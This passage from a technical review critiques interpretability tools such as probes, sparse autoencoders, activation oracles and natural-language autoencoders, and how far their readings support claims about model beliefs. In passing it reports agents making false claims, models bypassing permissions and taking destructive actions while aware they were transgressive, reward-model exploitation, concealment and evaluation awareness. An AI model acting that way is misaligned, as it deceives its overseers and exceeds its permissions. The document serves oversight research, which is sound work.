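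A probe can be useful without access to the model it monitors. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues recorded agents using email, shopping and other applications, and labelled misleading reports by comparing them with what the agents had done. They ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. This accuracy can't come from reading Gemini's beliefs or intentions, because the probe used only GLM's activations.

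Even with that AUROC, the probe isn't a good alarm. It caught 18.9% of the 37 transcripts containing false claims when its threshold flagged 1% of harmless turns, and 56.8% when the threshold flagged 2%. Transcripts in the study averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless transcripts of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Someone deciding whether to use the probe needs these figures more than an account of how it works.

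A developer who uses the same probe to claim that a model knew it was lying, or that deleting the probe's direction would make the model honest, needs much stronger evidence. Treating a low score as reassurance is also a stronger claim than treating a high score as an alarm, because it requires the probe to catch kinds of deception that were absent from its training data. Even a developer who only wants an alarm has to consider which other features of the training data correlated with the labels. Devbunova's usual probe would sort exam questions from chat well, but it flagged none of the conversational test prompts, and developers who want realistic tests are trying to make them look like ordinary conversation.

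## Feature dictionaries and the variables a model computes with

Researchers must decide what to look for before they train a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry, or latent, stands for. They usually want to know which variables the model computes with, but the SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activations accurately from a few latents.

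### What the training objective rewards

An SAE approximates an activation *h* as a fixed offset *b* plus a weighted sum of learned directions *d*ⱼ:

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The weights *z*ⱼ are the latents' activations. They are never negative, and most are zero on any one input. In the standard design, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises many or strongly active latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The directions have length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the weights. Other designs limit the number of active latents instead. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest on each input.

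Neither term in the SAE's training loss depends on the later layers. Suppose two networks are identical up to the SAE's layer, but in the later layers one uses only an object's colour and the other responds only to blue squares. The SAE receives the same activations from both networks and learns the same dictionary, so the dictionary can't show which network uses colour regardless of shape.

The penalty can even favour the wrong variables. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. Separate latents for blue and square each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent halfway between them needs an activation of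 √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options can reconstruct the activation exactly, so a dictionary with room for all nine combinations will tend to learn the combinations instead of the individual colours and shapes.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a variant that trains the dictionary to preserve the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This discourages latents for information that later layers don't use. But a "blue square" latent preserves the output as well as separate "blue" and "square" latents do, so training still favors combinations.

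A latent that is active on text about Einstein can prompt several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This text is about Einstein | The latent is active on new texts about Einstein and inactive on others |
| The model has learned to represent Einstein | A network with random weights yields no similar latent |
| The model uses this representation | Removing the latent changes the output in the way the claim predicts |

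Researchers usually name latents after the texts that activate them, so the name alone supports only the claim about the text.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual quality scores show that an SAE has found the right directions. They began with artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

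When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. One dictionary can therefore contain about five times as many true directions as another with the same reconstruction score. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible, but a design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

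Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
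| Directions fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and testing how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. The partly random dictionaries scored up to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. They conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

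That conclusion is sound, but the statement that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. No single random version did as well as the trained SAEs on every test, and the headline comparison uses the best random version for each test. Across two models and several designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

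The editing test copies latents from one city's activations to another's, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The dictionary with fixed random directions scored 0.554, little better than no edit.

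The version that matched the trained SAE on editing was only partly random. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, but a vector made of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times the concept direction meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. Training could therefore add a good deal of information. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity to the concept of only about 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681. The directions may still have been useful, since vectors with about that similarity to Luo and colleagues' steering vector kept most of its effect.

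In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, then scored how well automatically generated descriptions identified the words that activated each latent. In the larger models, trained and random networks often had similar scores. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

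In random networks, latents at every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained models those in later layers responded to a wider range. A latent that is active only on the word "London" is easy to describe correctly, but a random network can produce one too, because its activations still depend on the input word. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract latents are as well as how easy they are to describe.

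### Changing the dictionary's size or random seed

If SAEs found the model's own variables, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. One of them, active on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Others each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

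They then trained a second SAE on the directions of a large dictionary, to break its latents into parts. The Einstein latent split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This shows that the latents often aren't the smallest meaningful units, but the parts may not be the model's variables, because the second SAE has the same kind of objective as the first.

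Changing only the random seed also changes the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the latents of SAEs trained on identical data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if two measures of direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Smaller dictionaries overlapped more, as did older designs trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a limit on active latents.

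Many of the unshared latents were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description was accurate, yet the closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and activated on word fragments. A researcher with only one dictionary could easily take such a latent for a basic unit of the model.

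More recent work suggests that the most important latents are also the most stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still hurt the model's predictions much more. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface features such as fragments of words.

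Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different axes for the same region, as two maps can cover the same land with different grids. If so, a claim about the region may hold even when a claim about one latent doesn't.

Two latents with the same direction can still have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested for this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a latent, separately removed its partner from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The pass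 rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

The relative error at the layer where Li removed the latents shows why similar directions aren't enough:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two latents' directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across the parts of the images, and *r* is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Suppose the directions are nearly identical (*c* = 0.95) and the latents are equally strong (*r* = 1), but their activations agree less closely (ρ = 0.8). The error is then 1 + 1 − 1.52 = 0.48, which is above the limit of 0.25. This formula correctly predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

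Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. This almost never worked for latents without a close partner. This result can be consistent with the reproducible regions in GPT-2, because latents can span the same region without being active on the same inputs. The models and SAE designs also differed, so it is unclear how often a removal would carry over between seeds in a language model.

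### Detecting an input and changing an output

A latent's name describes what activates it, which doesn't show that the model then uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. Choosing latents by what activates them can miss the ones that produce a desired change.

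Hoang and colleagues measured the effects of removing an SAE latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts. Replacing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the latent would mix the effect of removing it with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, so they compared reconstructions with and without the latent. This isolates the latent's effect, but in a model already running on approximate activations.

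Few latents changed the logits in the same direction every time. Those involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, though these usually varied along several directions. Latents associated with copying a word from earlier in the prompt had widely scattered effects. That makes sense if such a latent helps to copy whichever word is relevant, because removing it would lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in the next. Averaging those changes over many prompts could make an important latent look useless, just as it made unit A look irrelevant in the toy model. Steering with the latent's direction might also fail, because no single word is always the right one to promote.

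A latent can also closely match a feature's direction and never respond to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small artificial network with known features. For each of 22 features, Bal found an SAE latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one.

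Some of these failures arose because the network saved space by storing pairs of features in opposite directions, such as *d* and −*d*. A latent pointing along *d* is active for one feature and inactive for the other, because its activation can't be negative. The latent therefore can't detect the second feature, and removing it has no effect on inputs that contain only that feature, but a researcher can still steer the feature by subtracting *d*. Accounting for the sign would expose this problem, but not the failures in which other latents crowded out the right one.

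Bal's percentages come from a network designed for the test. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matching latents for only 7 of 83 concepts, and 1 of those 7 was inactive when its concept was present. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### Replacement models

A transcoder is a dictionary trained to predict the output of part of a network, usually an MLP block, from that part's input. Replacing a model's MLP blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model, whose computation researchers can trace from one latent to the next. Researchers want to know how the original model produces its output, but transcoders are trained to approximate the MLP blocks' outputs with few active latents.

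Suppose one set of units in an MLP block passes on an object's colour and another passes on its shape. A transcoder could instead use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The "blue square" latent can compute max(0, blue + square − 1), where "blue" and "square" are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and write both properties to the output. The transcoder then matches the block's output on every coloured shape, with one active latent instead of two.

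The two mechanisms respond differently to changes. If the input contains blue but no shape, the original block passes on "blue", while every latent in the transcoder stays at zero. Disabling the original block's colour units leaves the shape intact, but removing the "blue square" latent deletes both colour and shape. Someone who traced the replacement model would wrongly conclude that the original recognises blue squares as a whole, and no test on ordinary coloured shapes would reveal the mistake.

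*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a version of this method that studies one prompt at a time. It keeps the original model's attention patterns for that prompt and adds fixed corrections for the transcoders' errors. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. *Circuit Tracing* also edits the original model and checks whether the replacement model predicted the effect. This is better evidence, but it covers only the edits tested.

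### Crosscoders and concepts that only look new

Developers would like to know what changes inside a model when they fine-tune it, for instance to turn a base model into a chat assistant. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activation but a separate direction in each model, and researchers take a latent whose base-model direction has almost zero length as a concept that fine-tuning introduced. A common version of the sparsity penalty is

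λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

The penalty can remove a concept from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model where it is weaker. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and λ is 1. If a concept has strength *s* in a model and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount *u* of it, that model adds (*s* − *u*)² + *u* to the loss. The loss is lowest when *u* = *s* − 0.5, or when *u* = 0 if *s* is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 1.5 of the concept in the chat model and none in the base model, so the concept looks new even though fine-tuning only made it five times stronger.

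A concept can look new to the chat model even if it is equally strong in the base model. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, incur a penalty of λ each, so the total is also 2λ. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent, and a researcher who notices only the chat latent will report a new concept.

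In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found both problems in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They got better results by limiting the number of active latents. A shared latent takes up one place within the limit where two separate latents would take up two, so training favours sharing. The limit also removes the pressure to shrink weak directions to zero.

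The opposite mistake is to assume that every model uses a shared latent in the same way. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary across four language models. For 88 of the 90 latents chosen for study, a single description fitted all four models, and steering with a shared latent pushed every model towards the same concept. But the paper cautions that its training objective rewards reconstruction, not equal causal effects, and that the models still differ partly in how they compute with a latent.

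### Detecting harmful requests and discovering unknown concepts

Dictionaries could still be useful even if they don't contain the model's own variables. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested one use, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared linear probes trained directly on activations with probes that could use only a few SAE latents, then tested both on kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

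The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A probe that used the single best latent couldn't fit even the training data well. A probe that combined around 20 latents fit the training data well, but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompts. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse there than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

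*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* broadened the comparison to many probing tasks with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. An easily described latent called "harmful request" may therefore be a worse detector than a direction nobody has tried to describe. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the latents are variables that the model uses.

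Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests suit probes, because researchers already knew the concept and had labels for it. A dictionary may be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind's own study supports this, since the latents helped the team notice misleading patterns in its training data. A latent used this way only has to suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means.

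Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used SAEs this way to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character, the roles users assign it and the characters in its stories. They started with latents active at certain positions in the conversation. They removed those that didn't distinguish the settings and, where possible, those that stopped responding when the instructions were reworded. They also required steering with a latent to have a consistent effect on the model's answers. At layer 17, this reduced 31,357 latents to 225. Some of the latents they found made a character behave like the assistant or admit to being an AI, including one group that made the model interrupt a role to discuss how to play it.

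These checks rule out many misleading names, but the researchers steered at twice each latent's peak activation, at every token. To show that the model relies on these latents when it plays a role, they would need to remove the latents when they are active at their ordinary strength.

Finding a latent that seems to track deception gives a researcher something to test, but failing to find one is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and so check that "a model will never lie". In Llama 3 8B, a second dictionary for the same activations contained mostly different latents, so searching one dictionary could easily miss a latent that another includes.

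## Reading a model's beliefs from its activations

Researchers must interpret an SAE's latents before using them to describe a model's state. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders instead turn activations directly into sentences, such as "the model suspects that this is a test". Developers use these sentences to support claims about what a model believed when it acted, and they usually want to know whether that belief affected the action. But oracles are trained to answer questions about a text, and autoencoders are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild an activation.

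### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" along with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own residual stream *h*, scaled to the same length:

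h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chat model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The correct answers all come from the text or its labels, because nobody has a record of what the model believed. An oracle could therefore do well by working out roughly what was in the text and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound.

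The confound affects questions about beliefs. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether their model that was trained to add a section sign during tests believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They compared the logits of the two answers, with the options presented in both orders. An oracle that can detect that the text is an exam question may favour "evaluation" even if the model has no belief about which it is in.

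Researchers can rule out text inversion by asking about something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever outputting it. They had trained the oracle only on the original model, so it could not have learned the secret from its own training. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is good evidence that oracles can read information from activations, but also that they are often wrong. They rarely express uncertainty, because their training doesn't teach them to.

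### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

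‖h − R(z)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The NLAs they trained on three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the description is true. Suppose a model has one kind of activation when it deletes a log to hide what it did and another when it deletes a log to save space. The verbaliser could write "hiding" for the first and "tidying" for the second, or the reverse. Once the reconstructor has learned which word goes with which activation, the error is the same either way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument in general form. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar system, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were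 better at classifying the same activations.

The first stage of training is the main thing tying the descriptions to ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser then learned to produce these summaries from activations, so it began by imitating guesses from context. That stage alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. In later training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable text. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, which suggests that their exact wording doesn't contain a hidden code. But this test can't detect a consistent misdescription, such as a mistaken use of "hiding", because paraphrasing and translation preserve the error.

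Researchers can check some of an NLA's claims against the input, and many are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes, but they tested this rule only on claims about the input. A plausible guess about a belief could also recur at neighbouring tokens, because those tokens share most of their context.

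Changes to training can reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the reconstructor to model a whole distribution of activations that fit a description, which curbed the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward from a judge model that checks claims against the text and its likely continuations. This made descriptions of the input more accurate. But the judge neither rewards nor penalises claims it can't check, including those about "the model's inner state", so the reward doesn't directly make claims about beliefs more accurate.

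Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can reveal information that a model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions than when given the document itself.

### What a belief claim implies

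Developers report such readings in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and safety. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, quote a recent card: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had not seen the bypass as legitimate. In the table, two imaginary models behave identically in the run the developer observes.

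| Model | View of the bypass | Action | Action if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous | Legitimate | Bypasses | Stops |
| Indifferent | Legitimate | Bypasses | Bypasses |

A perfect reading of each model's view would give the same result for both. To tell the models apart, the developer would have to change that view, for example by stating in the prompt that the bypass is forbidden, and see whether each model stops.

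Other claims are worrying rather than reassuring. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview draws a similar conclusion about earlier versions of that model, because features associated with concealment were active during some episodes. If a model knew beforehand that an action was wrong and took it anyway, no further experiment is needed to show that its knowledge didn't prevent the action. But the reading has to come from before the action. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers often take readings afterwards, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

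### Testing whether readings predict behaviour

Researchers can't check a model's beliefs directly, but they can check what it does when the prompt changes. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs. Karvonen and colleagues applied this standard to behaviours that arose naturally, using an automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

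They ran each model they studied on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time, and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one. An agent then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour. In each, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred.

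One of the behaviours was a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding code made little difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

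Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test those edits. After removing vague causes, results that didn't repeat and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

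A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other versions could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled latents up to five times. They could only read activations, because changing the activations or the prompt would be close or equivalent to running the experiment. The table shows AUROCs for the claims about Gemma.

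| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on the unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no significant difference, and neither did letting Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

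### Why the readings didn't help

The main reason Karvonen and colleagues give is that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link for only 3, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions at every token raised this to 1.2%.

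Weaker clues were common but mostly repeated information already in the conversation. A judge found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Combining these clues with the predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001. The NLA did change the predictor's answers, and tended to shift them toward "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

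A description can fit the context and still mislead a predictor about what caused a behaviour. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The NLA descriptions at that token were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its probability, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would matter.

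In other cases the NLA helped. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The NLA descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented whether a model can generate text, so the predictor correctly became more confident that the edit would have no effect.

These results make sense because an activation records one value from one run, while the effect of an edit depends on another run and on how later layers respond to the edit. In the toy model, a perfect description of unit B would give the value of *x* but would not show that the output does not depend on B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal claims may require access to the weights or circuits. They also leave open the possibility that the activations contain the causal information but current tools fail to extract it.

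Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used an NLA to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved for only the first 100 training steps. Giving the NLA more layers and earlier tokens didn't help with this task, although it improved results on most of their other tests.

### Where the tools have helped

The same kinds of tools do help in auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden goal or secret and an investigator tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. Agents using an NLA could discover this motive without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, whose training included an invented paper about those flaws.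 When a description names that paper, the name may come from the verbaliser's weights instead of the activation. The source hardly matters to someone searching for the motive, but the uncertainty weakens the claim that the activation contained this information. The oracle that found secret words is better evidence that activations contain what a tool reports, because it began as a copy of the original model.

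Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to what the investigator has to find. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation, but the causes in CHIVE were ordinary parts of the prompt, so the predictor learns little from finding them active.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe how their test differs from practical use. Most CHIVE behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards discuss more sophisticated ones, such as fooling a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average. And detecting a state such as concealment can be valuable even if nobody knows what it caused. These are good reasons not to treat the result as refuting every belief claim. But Karvonen and colleagues still consider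 causal claims based on these tools only suggestive evidence, and they note that most system-card case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

Another defence is that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as Russian well before it replied. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models short descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the NLA paper, and had them guess the causes. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote these short descriptions already knew the causes, so their wording may have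 helped the models.

Independent methods have supported some readings of states that a model didn't mention. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula it always gave an odd number, and larger rewards made even answers more common. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did.

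This evidence is much stronger than reading the activations alone, because it includes tests of the counterfactual. The prompt edits are the clearest evidence that the reward influenced the answer, but anyone could have thought of them after reading the prompt. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate analysis based on SAE latents supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. But the SAE analysis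 doesn't show that the model had no such plan.

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA description of any of those tokens referred to a test. They flagged 4% of real coding sessions, compared with more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate, steering it away lowered the rate, and making prompts more realistic tended to lower it too.

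These checks show that the measure responds to signs of a test, but it may partly detect format, as Devbunova's probe did. One description counted as evidence of awareness mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of exam questions), and the realistic versions removed the exam format. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It also doesn't show whether awareness changed what the model did.

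### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to answer questions such as "If the parameters max/min were renamed to a/b, would your description change?" They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. They also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answers, a task their training hadn't covered. On the new CHIVE claims, their AUROCs were within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

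A model might predict its own behaviour by examining its internal state or by learning general patterns in how it behaves. To separate these explanations, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so there was no sign that either had used information unavailable to an outsider.

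Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors were less accurate with them than with the conversation alone, because many of the explanations were specific, confident and wrong.

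## Scores that grade circuits and attributions

CHIVE grades an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what a model does when its prompt changes. Researchers usually grade a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They want to know whether the circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour, but the score measures how well the model performs under one kind of ablation. Common tests of input attributions have a similar problem because they delete parts of the input.

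### What a score of 100% means

The usual score for a circuit *C* is

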